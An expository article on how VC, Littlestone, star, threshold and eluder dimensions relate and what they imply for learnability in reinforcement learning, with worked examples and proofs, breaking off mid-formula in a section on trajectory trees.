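# VC, Littlestone and eluder dimension as measures of learnability in reinforcement learning

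## What does a reinforcement learner have to learn, and what do the three dimensions count?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner takes actions in an unknown environment, receives numerical rewards, and has to find by trial and error a way of acting that earns a high total. Well-known applications include playing Go, controlling robots and training language models to reason. In all of them the learner could face far more situations than it can try, so it starts with a fixed collection of candidate rules or predictions and uses experience to pick a good one. Choosing from a richer collection generally takes more experience, and learning theorists try to express that richness as a single number. Since the 1970s they have had such a number for sorting examples into two categories, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, and it works almost perfectly. The Littlestone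 dimension serves the same purpose for predictions made one after another, and the eluder dimension grew out of the study of exploration. One can calculate all three from the collection alone, without knowing the environment.

### The decision process

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state, chooses one of $A$ available actions, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The episode ends after $H$ decisions, where $H$ is called the horizon, and the process restarts. Theorists usually scale the rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. The learner does not know the reward function or the transition probabilities.

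A policy $\pi$ is a map from states to actions, and its value $V^\pi$ is the average total reward of an episode under $\pi$. The value function $V_h^\pi(x)$ is the average total reward still to come when the learner is in state $x$ at step $h$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(x,a)$ is the same quantity when the learner first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Some policy $\pi^\star$ is best from every state, and a learner that knows its Q-function $Q^\star$ can act optimally by taking the action with the largest $Q^\star$ in each state.

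One can work out $Q^\star$ backwards from the end of the episode. For any function $g$ of states and actions, the Bellman operator at step $h$ produces a new function

$$(\mathcal{T}_h g)(x,a) = r_h(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} g(x',a')\right],$$

where $r_h(x,a)$ is the mean reward and $x'$ is the random next state. No reward comes after step $H$, so $Q^\star_{H+1}=0$, and then $Q^\star_h = \mathcal{T}_h Q^\star_{h+1}$ for every earlier step. Take a process with two decisions. Going left pays 0.2 at once and leads to an empty room. Going right pays nothing and leads to a room with two levers, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.1. The second-step values are 0.8 and 0.1, so going right is worth 0.8 and going left 0.2, although a learner that looked only at the immediate reward would go left.

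*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) identifies two difficulties that separate reinforcement learning from ordinary supervised learning, and the example contains both. The learner has to explore, because it learns about the levers only by going right. Errors also amplify, because a wrong estimate of a lever's value leads to a wrong estimate of the first move's value.

### Problems with a single decision

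When $H=1$, the second difficulty disappears. In this setting, called the contextual bandit, the learner sees a state, usually called the context, and picks one action, and the episode ends with the reward. With only one possible state, it becomes the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions. In the structured version, the learner knows a class of possible reward functions, and playing action $a$ returns $f(a)$ plus noise for some unknown $f$ in the class. The learner must still explore, because it sees only the reward of the action it took.

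Classification is also a one-step problem. The state is the object to classify, the actions are the labels, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. With two labels, the reward always reveals the right one, because a 0 means it was the other label, but with a hundred labels a 0 rules out only one of them. In both cases, the learner's choice has no effect on which object comes next, but once $H$ exceeds 1, its actions determine which states it sees.

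### Access and success

The amount of experience a learner needs depends on how it can gather that experience. With online access, it can only run whole episodes from the starting state, so to observe a remote state it must first find a way there. A generative model is a simulator that lets the learner choose any state and action, then returns a reward and a next state. The learner can use it to imitate an episode by querying along a path, which takes $H$ queries. A problem that can't be solved with few generative queries therefore can't be solved with few episodes either, but a method that relies on the simulator may have no online equivalent.

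There are two common ways to keep score. The PAC criterion ("probably approximately correct") fixes an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and requires the learner, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to return a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of a target. The sample complexity is the number of samples this takes. Regret instead adds up what the learner loses along the way. If it plays policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

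$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^\star - V^{\pi^k}\right),$$

with $V^\star$ the value of the optimal policy. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to $K$; if regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. A PAC learner may play terrible policies for as long as it is gathering data, and only the policy it hands over at the end counts. Regret charges for every bad episode, so it fits online access, where the learner really plays each one.

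### Why the learner needs a class

If there are few states, the learner can keep a table with an entry for every state and action. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) recall in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* that the best possible regret then grows with the square root of the number of state–action pairs. A table is useless for a robot whose state is a camera image, because the robot may never see the same image twice. It has to apply what it learns in some states to others, which it can do by assuming a class of candidates. A policy class $\Pi$ is a set of candidate policies, such as everything that a neural network of a given shape can compute. A value class $\mathcal{F}$ holds candidates for $Q^\star$, with one set $\mathcal{F}_h$ for each step. A model class holds candidates for the rewards and transitions. Every model or value function yields the policy of taking the action that looks best in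 each state, so either kind of class converts into a policy class of at most the same size. Li points out that a policy class cannot be converted into a value or model class in return.

Naming a class does not by itself make the problem tractable. For some policy classes every learner, even one with a generative model, needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ |\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

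where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of states. Up to logarithms (and factors of $H$) a simple online method attains each of the three terms. The learner can try every policy in turn, which costs $|\Pi|$. It can keep a table, which costs $|\mathcal{X}|A$. Or it can choose all its actions at random and, to judge a given policy, keep only the episodes in which the random actions happened to match that policy's choices. A match has probability $1/A^H$, so each kept episode gets weight $A^H$. One batch of random episodes serves to judge all policies at once, and the size of the class then enters only through its logarithm. None of the three is much comfort: with two actions and thirty decisions $A^H$ is already above a billion.

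To do better, one can make assumptions about how the class fits the environment. Realizability means that the class contains the truth, which is $\pi^\star\in\Pi$ for a policy class and $Q^\star_h\in\mathcal{F}_h$ at every step for a value class. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman operator to any $f\in\mathcal{F}_{h+1}$ gives a function $\mathcal{T}_h f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$. Completeness is the stronger assumption, because applying the operator backwards from the zero function after the last step produces $Q^\star_H$, then $Q^\star_{H-1}$ and so on, and under completeness all of these lie in the class. Completeness is also an awkward assumption, because enlarging the class can break it. Adding one function $f$ to $\mathcal{F}_{h+1}$ is enough if $\mathcal{T}_h f$ is not in $\mathcal{F}_h$.

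The agnostic objective drops both assumptions. The learner only has to find a policy $\hat\pi$ with $V^{\hat\pi} \ge \max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^\pi - \varepsilon$, one nearly as good as the best policy in $\Pi$, even if that best policy is bad. Classification theory has long used this objective, which requires no assumptions about the environment.

Another measure is the size of the class itself. For a finite class, this is the number of functions, and sample sizes usually depend on its logarithm. For an infinite class, we can instead use the covering number at distance $\varepsilon$, which is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them at every point. For example, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all constant functions with values between 0 and 1 at distance 0.1. For linear functions with $d$ bounded parameters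 and bounded features, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives a covering number whose logarithm is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Covering numbers do not help with functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Two different functions of this kind differ by 1 at some point, so at any distance below one half the covering number equals the number of functions. For such classes, the three dimensions offer a finer measure than counting.

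### Three ways to measure a class of 0/1 functions

A policy with two actions is a function from states to 0 and 1, so what follows applies directly to policy classes. For example, the state might be the reading on a gauge, which is low, middle or high, numbered 1 to 3. Of the four candidate policies, three open a valve (action 1) at or above readings 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the fourth never opens it.

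| | reading 1 | reading 2 | reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class in the table shatters reading 2 on its own, since $f_2$ labels it 1 and $f_3$ labels it 0. No policy in the table opens the valve at the lower of two readings and closes it at the higher one, so the class shatters no pair of readings and its VC dimension is 1.

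The idea goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971). Their paper, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, studies when observed frequencies approach the true probabilities for all events in a class at once. They defined $m(r)$ as the largest number of labellings a class can produce on $r$ points. The valve policies are rays on a line, for which $m(r)=r+1$, so three points can receive only four of the eight possible labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either $m(r)=2^r$ for every $r$, or $m(r)$ is at most $r^n+1$, where $n$ is the first $r$ at which $m(r)$ is less than $2^r$. In the second case, the VC dimension is $n-1$. Once the number of draws $l$ is at least $2/\varepsilon^2$, the probability that any frequency in the class is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $4\,m(2l)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/8}$. If $m$ grows only polynomially,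 this bound goes to zero as $l$ grows, so with enough draws the rule with the fewest errors on the sample is probably close to the best rule in the class. Later work showed that, for random examples with two labels, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Now suppose an opponent presents the examples one at a time, in an order it chooses, and the learner has to predict each label before seeing the correct one. The opponent can adapt its choices to what has happened so far, so we represent them as a tree. Each node holds a point and has two branches, one for label 0 and one for label 1, and the labels along every path from top to bottom must agree with some function in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. The following tree for the valve policies has depth 2.

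```
                reading 2
              0 /       \ 1
        reading 3       reading 1
        0 /   \ 1       0 /   \ 1
        f4     f3       f2     f1
```

A complete tree of depth 3 has eight paths, and each path needs its own function. There are only four functions, so the Littlestone dimension is 2.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, showed that this depth is exactly the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, provided that some function in the class labels every point correctly. The opponent can force this many mistakes by starting at the top of the tree, declaring each prediction wrong and following the branch for the correct label. Some function still agrees with all the declared labels when the opponent reaches the bottom. The learner can avoid making more mistakes than this by keeping a list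 of the functions that agree with all labels so far. For each new point, it splits the list by label and predicts the label whose part has the deeper tree. After a wrong prediction, the remaining functions have a tree at least one level shallower, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed the original depth. A cruder learner predicts with the majority of the remaining functions and at least halves the list at every mistake, so its mistakes are bounded by $\log_2$ of the number of functions. For the four valve policies, this bound is also 2.

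Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for bandit problems a quarter of a century later, in their 2013 paper *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They described a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters, but everything she tells them must be new, meaning that it does not clearly follow from what she has said before. The eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before the reporters work out her position. For a class of 0/1 functions, a sequence of points is an eluder sequence for a function $h$ in the class if, at each point, some function in the class differs from $h$ there and agrees with $h$ at all the earlier points. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence over all choices of $h$.

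With $f_4$, the policy that never opens the valve, as the reference, the readings 1, 2, 3 in that order form an eluder sequence.

| reading | policies still possible | who disagrees here | true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $f_1, f_2, f_3, f_4$ | $f_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | $f_2, f_3, f_4$ | $f_2$ | 0 |
| 3 | $f_3, f_4$ | $f_3$ | 0 |

Each answer eliminates one policy, and the next value stays undetermined until the sequence ends. There are only three readings, and a reading whose value is known cannot appear again, so no sequence can be longer and the eluder dimension is 3. The order matters, because if the high reading comes first and its value is 0, only $f_4$ is left and the sequence stops after one point. The eluder dimension is therefore a worst case over orders and answers. At each point, one remaining function that disagrees with the others is enough to continue the sequence, whereas a Littlestone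 tree needs both labels to lead to a full subtree.

The VC, Littlestone and eluder dimensions are 1, 2 and 3 on three points, but the gaps between them widen as points are added. For a gauge with $n$ readings, the same arguments give 1, $\log_2(n+1)$ rounded down, and $n$. With a thousand readings, the dimensions are 1, 9 and 1,000. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) states the eluder result for exactly this class.

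Russo and Van Roy's own definition is for real-valued reward functions and uses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ instead of requiring exact agreement. Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, credits the discrete version to Foster, Rakhlin, Simchi-Levi and Xu in 2021. When the functions are policies, the discrete version is called the policy eluder dimension. Theorists still use the real-valued version. For example, *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses it to control how long uncertainty can persist along a sequence of actions.

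### The question

Classification has the VC dimension and online prediction has the Littlestone dimension, and Russo and Van Roy used a small example to show why exploration needs a third measure. There are $n$ actions, of which one gives reward 1 and the rest give 0. The class consists of $n$ functions, each assigning 1 to a single action and 0 to the others. Its VC dimension is 1 because no function assigns 1 to two actions. Its Littlestone dimension is also 1, because a learner that predicts 0 until it meets the exception makes only one mistake, as Littlestone had observed for the same kind of class. If actions are drawn at random and the learner only has to predict their rewards, always predicting 0 is wrong in one case out of $n$. But a learner that has to find the rewarding action must try them one after another, and its regret grows in proportion to $n$.

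Observing a value of 1 for one action settles the values of all the others in this class. But an explorer needs a guarantee that it will learn something useful, and observing a 0 rules out only that action. The eluder dimension reflects this worst case. Russo and Van Roy give it as $n$ for this class, but strictly it is $n-1$, because after $n-1$ zeros the last action must have value 1.

That result favours the eluder dimension on only one bandit problem. It falls well short of what is known about VC dimension in classification, where a class can be learned from random examples, whatever their distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In a decision process, the learner must also deal with transitions, and there are several kinds of class it could use and several forms of access it could have to the process. A number that depends only on the class ignores all of this. Li and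 colleagues, who studied the combinatorial version of the eluder dimension with the history of VC dimension in mind, explicitly did not claim that it is fundamental to online reinforcement learning. Does any such number, one of these three or another, determine what can be learned in reinforcement learning, as VC dimension does in classification?

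## How do the dimensions relate to one another?

The valve policies have VC dimension 1, Littlestone dimension 2 and eluder dimension 3. For any class of 0/1 functions, the VC dimension is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is at most the eluder dimension. The gaps between them can be very large, and much of what theorists know about these gaps comes from two simpler patterns of disagreement, the star and the threshold.

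### Why the order never changes

The Littlestone dimension of a class is at least its VC dimension. If the class shatters $d$ points, we can build a tree of depth $d$ with the first point at the root, the second at both nodes of the next level, the third at all four nodes below that, and so on. Each path through the tree corresponds to one labelling of the $d$ points, and the class contains a function for every labelling, so its Littlestone dimension is at least $d$. It can be larger because a Littlestone tree may use different points on different branches.

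In a complete tree of depth $d$, any function $h$ in the class defines a path from the root that follows, at each node, the branch matching the value of $h$. This path passes through $d$ points. At each point, the other branch leads to some function in the class that agrees with $h$ at all the earlier points and differs from it at this one. The $d$ points are therefore an eluder sequence for $h$, so the eluder dimension is at least $d$. Hanneke observes that, since $h$ was arbitrary, a large Littlestone dimension implies long eluder sequences around every function in the class.

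### Stars and thresholds

Hanneke and Yang introduced the star number in 2015 to study active learning, in which the learner sees unlabelled examples and chooses which to have labelled. Given a reference function in the class, a set of points is a star set if, for each point, some function in the class differs from the reference at that point and agrees with it at all the others. The star number is the size of the largest star set over all choices of reference.

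The star number can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. Linear classifiers in the plane, which label the two sides of a line differently, have VC dimension 3. However many points are placed on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The points therefore form a star set around the classifier that labels them all 0, so the star number is infinite. If the true classifier may differ from this one at a single unknown point, an active learner has to query the points one by one.

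A threshold pattern relative to a reference function is a sequence of points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$, where $f_i$ agrees with the reference at every point before $x_i$ and differs from it at $x_i$ and every later point. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest such pattern over all reference functions in the class.

In the patterns for four points below, a 1 means that the function differs from the reference, a 0 means that it agrees, and an asterisk means that it may do either.

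```
          eluder           star         threshold
       x1 x2 x3 x4     x1 x2 x3 x4     x1 x2 x3 x4
f1      1  *  *  *      1  0  0  0      1  1  1  1
f2      0  1  *  *      0  1  0  0      0  1  1  1
f3      0  0  1  *      0  0  1  0      0  0  1  1
f4      0  0  0  1      0  0  0  1      0  0  0  1
```

Replacing every asterisk with 0 gives a star, and replacing every asterisk with 1 gives a threshold pattern. Both are eluder sequences, so neither the star number nor the threshold dimension can exceed the eluder dimension. The star number and the threshold dimension are each at least as large as the VC dimension, because a class that shatters a set of points produces every pattern on those points.

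The threshold dimension also has a loose tie to the Littlestone dimension, which goes back to work by Saharon Shelah in model theory, a branch of logic:

$$\lfloor \log_2 \mathrm{Tdim}(\mathcal{F}) \rfloor \;\le\; \mathrm{Ldim}(\mathcal{F}) \;\le\; 2^{\mathrm{Tdim}(\mathcal{F})}.$$

The left inequality follows from binary search. With the middle point of a threshold pattern at the top of a tree, each label rules out about half of the functions in the pattern, as in the tree for the valve policies. The right inequality is harder to prove. Together, the inequalities show that one dimension is finite exactly when the other is, but they allow their values to differ exponentially.

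### Eluder sequences as coloured graphs

A small star number does not keep the eluder dimension small. The valve policies have star number 2 however many readings the gauge has, while their eluder dimension equals the number of readings. Nor is a small threshold dimension enough, since a class whose functions each assign 1 to a single point has threshold dimension 2 at most. But Li and colleagues proved that the two together do limit it:

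$$\max\{\mathrm{Sdim},\mathrm{Tdim}\} \;\le\; \mathrm{Edim} \;\le\; 4^{\max\{\mathrm{Sdim},\mathrm{Tdim}\}}.$$

This holds both for the maximum over reference functions and for each reference function separately. The lower bound follows from the observation about star numbers. The proof of the upper bound turns an eluder sequence into a graph.

For an eluder sequence of length $m$, the array above has exactly one asterisk for each pair of positions $j<i$, which records whether $f_j$ agrees with the reference at the later point $x_i$. The pattern can therefore be drawn as a complete graph with the $m$ positions as vertices. The edge between $j$ and $i$ is red if $f_j$ agrees with the reference at $x_i$ and blue if it differs. Every eluder pattern gives a red-blue colouring of this graph, and every such colouring comes from a pattern.

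If all the lines among some $k$ of the dots are red, then keeping only those positions leaves a pattern in which every asterisk is 0, which is a star of size $k$. If the lines are all blue, every asterisk is 1 and the pattern is a threshold pattern of length $k$. So the problem is to find a large group of dots joined by lines of a single colour. Ramsey theory, a part of combinatorics, studies how large such groups must be. For example, six dots always contain a single-coloured triangle, so every eluder sequence of length 6 contains a star or a threshold pattern of length 3.

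For longer sequences, we can use the fact that any $4^k$ dots contain a group of $k+1$ joined by lines of a single colour. To find such a group, we start with any dot. At least half of its lines have the same colour. We keep only the dots at the other ends of those lines and pick the next dot from them. Since $4^k = 2^{2k}$, we can make $2k$ picks before only one dot remains. Each picked dot has lines of a single colour to all the dots picked after it and to the last remaining dot. At least $k$ of the $2k$ picks share that colour, and together with the last dot they form the group.

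If the star number and the threshold dimension are both at most $k$, no group of $k+1$ can exist, so the eluder sequence has fewer than $4^k$ points.

Li and colleagues used a random construction to show that this exponential bound is not an artefact of the proof. The construction has $N$ points, a constant reference function and $N$ further functions. Each $f_j$ agrees with the reference before $x_j$, differs from it at $x_j$, and takes values set by fair coin tosses at later points. The eluder dimension is $N$ regardless of the coin tosses.

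A given choice of $k$ points and $k$ functions forms a star or a threshold pattern only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ coins land in a prescribed way, which has probability at most $2^{-k(k-1)/2}$. There are only about $N^{2k}$ choices, so once $k$ is a little above $4\log_2 N$, the expected number of patterns of length $k$ falls below 1, and some outcome of the coins produces none. Two short lemmas extend this result from constant references to every reference in the class, but they double the bound. With $N = 2^{20}$, there is therefore a class whose eluder dimension is over a million and whose star number and threshold dimension are both at most 162.

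### Counting the functions

Two years later, Hanneke found a much simpler limit on the eluder dimension, which the literature had missed. For every finite class of 0/1 functions,

$$\log_2|\mathcal{F}| \;\le\; \mathrm{Edim}(\mathcal{F}) \;\le\; |\mathcal{F}|-1.$$

The upper bound follows from counting the functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ in an eluder sequence. If $j<i$, then $f_i$ agrees with the reference at $x_j$ and $f_j$ does not, so the functions are all different. None of them is the reference, so $m\le|\mathcal{F}|-1$.

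The lower bound uses the pigeonhole principle. We pick a point at which some two functions in the class disagree. At least half of the functions give the same label there, so we keep those and discard the rest. We repeat this with the remaining functions until only one is left, which takes at least $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$ steps. At each point we picked, some function disagrees with the surviving function but agrees with it on all earlier points, so the points form an eluder sequence for that function.

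Littlestone's majority learner, which halves its list of functions at every mistake, gives the opposite inequality for the Littlestone dimension. Putting everything in one line,

$$\mathrm{VC} \;\le\; \mathrm{Ldim} \;\le\; \log_2|\mathcal{F}| \;\le\; \mathrm{Edim} \;\le\; |\mathcal{F}|-1.$$

I think it matters for reinforcement learning on which side of the logarithm each dimension falls.

The VC and Littlestone dimensions are at most $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$, and they can stay finite when the class $\mathcal{F}$ is infinite. The eluder dimension of a 0/1 class is always at least $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$.

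Every infinite class of 0/1 functions has infinite eluder dimension, because one of the two labels always leaves infinitely many functions and the halving argument can continue forever. Such a class even has a single eluder sequence of infinite length. For example, if the gauge on the valve could show any real number, the class of valve policies would be infinite, with VC dimension 1 and infinite eluder dimension. The halving argument also works for policies with $A$ actions, where the lower bound becomes $\log_A|\Pi|$, but it fails if infinitely many labels are possible. The class of all constant functions with whole-number values is infinite, but its eluder dimension is 1 because a single observation identifies the function.

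Li and colleagues presented their theorem partly as a test of finiteness, since it shows that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. For two labels, it is enough to check whether the class itself is finite. The theorem's numerical bounds are still informative for finite classes, all of which pass the test.

Hanneke's other inequality concerns the star number and the Littlestone dimension:

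$$\mathrm{Sdim}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\mathrm{Ldim}(\mathcal{F}) \;\ge\; \log_2|\mathcal{F}|.$$

The proof uses a game in which a learner must identify an unknown function in the class and may ask for its value at any input. Each question has an answer that leaves at least half of the remaining candidates, so in the worst case the learner needs at least $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$ questions.

The learner can use Littlestone's optimal strategy, which predicts a label for every point from the answers so far. These predictions form a function $g$, which may lie outside the class. Hanneke and Yang showed that there is a set of points, no larger than the star number $\mathrm{Sdim}$, on which at most one function in the class agrees with $g$ throughout. The learner asks about every point in this set. If every answer matches $g$, only one candidate is left. If some answer differs, the strategy has made a mistake,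 which lowers the Littlestone dimension of the remaining candidates by at least 1. The learner therefore needs at most $\mathrm{Ldim}$ rounds of at most $\mathrm{Sdim}$ questions each.

It follows that no infinite class has both a finite star number and a finite Littlestone dimension. Hanneke concludes that an infinite class cannot allow both differentially private learning, whose output may depend only slightly on any one person's data, and large savings from active learning. Private learning requires a finite Littlestone dimension, and the savings require a finite star number.

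### Three classes of the same size

The inequalities are easier to compare on classes with equally many functions. Each of the following has 1,024, so $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|=10$ and $|\mathcal{F}|-1=1{,}023$.

| class | VC | Littlestone | star | threshold | eluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thresholds on 1,023 points | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| singletons and the zero function on 1,023 points | 1 | 1 | 1,023 | 2 | 1,023 |
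| parities on 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The thresholds are the valve policies for a gauge with 1,023 readings, so the earlier formulas give their VC, Littlestone and eluder dimensions. Changing a threshold function at one point gives another threshold function only if the point is next to the step. There is one such point on each side of the step, so the star number is 2. Around the zero function, which is 0 everywhere, the star number is only 1, although Li and colleagues give 2. With the zero function as reference, the other 1,023 functions form a threshold pattern, so the threshold dimension is also 1,023.

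The singletons are the functions from Russo and Van Roy's example with a single rewarding action, and adding the zero function leaves both the VC and the Littlestone dimension at 1. All 1,023 points form a star set around the zero function. The threshold dimension is 2. With the singleton at $a$ as the reference, the singleton at $b$ differs from it at both $b$ and $a$, and the zero function differs from it only at $a$, so $b, a$ is a threshold pattern of length 2. A longer pattern would need two functions that differ at three points, but no two functions in the class differ at more than two.

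A parity function looks at a chosen subset of the 10 bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Some choice of subset produces any given labeling of the ten inputs that contain a single 1, so the class shatters these inputs and every entry is at least 10. The Littlestone dimension is at most 10 because the class has only 2^10 functions. The eluder dimension is also at most 10, because the points of an eluder sequence must be linearly independent in arithmetic modulo 2. The star number and threshold dimension cannot exceed the eluder dimension.

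Parities thus have the smallest eluder dimension possible for a class of their size, and the other two classes have the largest. Parities have a larger VC dimension than the other two, however. For the thresholds, the product of star number and Littlestone dimension is 20, only twice the minimum of 10, so Hanneke's inequality can't be improved much for that class.

Thresholds and singletons have the same VC and eluder dimensions, but they can be learned at different rates, even in ordinary classification. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied learners that may output any function consistent with a random sample of size $n$. They fixed the data distribution and asked how fast the expected error falls as $n$ grows. It falls exponentially for every such learner exactly when there is no infinite eluder sequence around the true function. Otherwise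 the guaranteed rate is $1/n$ at best. On the natural numbers, the rate is $1/n$ for thresholds and the slower $\log(n)/n$ for singletons. Hanneke and Xu first expected the star number to separate these two rates, but it does not in general, so they defined a hybrid of star sets and eluder sequences instead.

### Shrinking sets of candidates

The star number and the eluder dimension can also be described in terms of version spaces. The version space of a data set is the set of all functions in the class that agree with it. If a fixed function $h$ in the class supplies the labels, different choices of points give different version spaces. Hanneke showed that the VC dimension of this collection of version spaces is exactly the star number around $h$.

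Suppose $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is a star set around $h$ with functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$. Observing the value of $h$ at $x_i$ rules out $f_i$ and none of the others, so we can leave any subset of the $m$ functions in the version space by choosing which points to observe. The version spaces therefore shatter the set of functions. Conversely, if for each $i$ some data set rules out $f_i$ and keeps the others, that data set contains a point at which only $f_i$ differs from $h$, and these points form a star set.

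The order of an eluder sequence matters. Observing $x_1$ rules out $f_1$ and keeps all the later functions, observing $x_2$ then rules out $f_2$, and so on, so the version space shrinks at every step. The eluder dimension around $h$ is the largest possible number of such steps, so it measures how slowly data can narrow down the candidates. This number is also the threshold dimension of the collection of version spaces, but Hanneke could not yet point to any consequence of this identity for learning.

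Blondal, Hatami and colleagues have since found one by a different method, in *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (2026). They use a parameter called height, which Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski introduced for a problem in topology. Any group of functions in the class defines a partial function, which takes their common value wherever they all agree and is blank everywhere else. The height is the number of partial functions in the longest chain in which each one extends the one before it by filling in blanks.

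Blondal and colleagues proved that the height is the eluder dimension plus 1. To turn an eluder sequence for $h$ into a chain, we start with the common part of $h, f_1,\dots,f_m$, then drop $f_1$, then $f_2$, and so on until only $h$ remains. Dropping $f_i$ fills in the value at $x_i$, because all the later functions agree with $h$ there. This gives a chain of $m+1$ functions. Conversely, any chain gives an eluder sequence in the same way.

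Height has also been used to study replicability, the requirement that a learner give consistent results on fresh samples from the same source. Any finite class has an accurate learner whose output, with high probability, belongs to a fixed list of functions, and the length of that list is at most the height. The learner goes through the partly blank functions, starting with those that have the most blanks, and accepts the first one with a low enough error on the sample. The permitted error is smaller for functions with fewer blanks, which keeps all the likely outputs on a single chain.

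Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski showed that when the values of $N$ functions on $N$ points are all chosen by coin flips, the height is very likely to be at most a constant times $\log N$. The eluder dimension of a typical class is therefore close to the smallest value that Hanneke's count allows. Li and colleagues got a much larger value from their random construction because they fixed half of the function values in advance and chose only the rest at random.

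### Why the colouring argument needs two values

A 0/1 function either agrees with the reference at a point or differs from it, and these two cases became the two colours. A real-valued function can also differ a little. At scale $\varepsilon$, a point $x_i$ extends an eluder sequence if some function differs from the reference there by more than $\varepsilon$, while its squared differences at the earlier points sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. A star has the same condition, except that the sum runs over all the other points. For a threshold pattern, Li and colleagues tried the natural definition, which adds to the eluder condition a difference of more than $\varepsilon$ at every later point.

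The following example rules out any similar theorem under this definition. Let the reference be 0 everywhere, and let $f_j$ be 0 before $x_j$, 1 at $x_j$ and 0.99 at every later point. At scale 0.995, all $N$ points form an eluder sequence. Although the functions resemble thresholds, the threshold dimension around this reference is 1, because 0.99 is too small to count as a difference. The star number is 2, because one squared difference of 0.99 fits within the allowance of $0.995^2$ but two do not.

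A looser definition might cover this example, but whether $f_j$ belongs in a star also depends on the sum of its squared differences over many points, and several small differences can together exceed the limit when no single one does. The colour of a line can encode only the relation between two positions, so it cannot capture this sum. Li and colleagues left the real-valued case open, and Hanneke later bounded the real-valued eluder dimension using covering numbers in place of the number of functions.

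## Is a policy class with small VC dimension easy to learn in reinforcement learning?

A policy class with small VC dimension is easy to learn when there is one decision, two actions and a reward that reveals the right label, because the problem is then classification. Given about $(\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ random examples, the policy in the class with the fewest errors on them is, with probability $1-\delta$, within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the class. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes this case as the standard that a theory of reinforcement learning should meet, since no other learner improves on picking the policy with the fewest errors by more than logarithmic factors.

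If the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, the number of rounds it needs grows by just a constant factor. It can choose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin, then evaluate each policy on the rounds where the coin's choice matches the policy's, which is about half of them for any policy. In an episode of $H$ decisions, however, the coin's choices match a given policy's at every step with probability only $2^{-H}$.

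### Trajectory trees

Classification needs few examples because each labelled example tests every candidate. An episode shows what happens under only one sequence of actions, so it is of little use for judging a policy that would have acted differently at the second step. Running each policy separately takes a number of episodes proportional to $|\Pi|$, whereas classification needs only $\log|\Pi|$ examples. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, showed how to use a generative model to reuse experience across policies. Their results also cover partially observable processes (POMDPs), in which a policy receives only some signal of the state. For example, a lift simulator may track how long each rider has waited, while the controller detects only which call buttons people have pressed.

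With two actions, the method builds a binary tree from the starting state. The learner queries the simulator once for each action at that state, which gives two rewards and two next states. It then queries both actions at each new state, and repeats this until the tree has depth $H$. The tree has $2^H$ leaves, and building it takes $2^{H+1}-2$ queries.

Any deterministic policy picks out one path from the root to a leaf, and the rewards along that path add up to the policy's return on the tree. The path is distributed like a real episode under that policy, because we could have drawn the path first and filled in the rest of the tree afterwards. The average return over $m$ independent trees is an unbiased estimate $\hat V^\pi$ of the policy's value, and the same $m$ trees give an estimate for every policy. For a finite class, about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ trees make all the estimates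 accurate at once.

For an infinite class, the VC dimension $d$ takes the place of $\log|\Pi|$. The $m$ trees have fewer than $m2^{H+1}$ nodes between them, and two policies can have different returns on a tree only if they choose different actions at some node. Sauer's lemma, a sharper form of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's polynomial bound, allows the class at most $(ek/d)^d$ ways of assigning actions to $k$ nodes. On the $m$ trees, the policies can therefore behave in at most

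$$\left(\frac{e\,m\,2^{H+1}}{d}\right)^{d}$$

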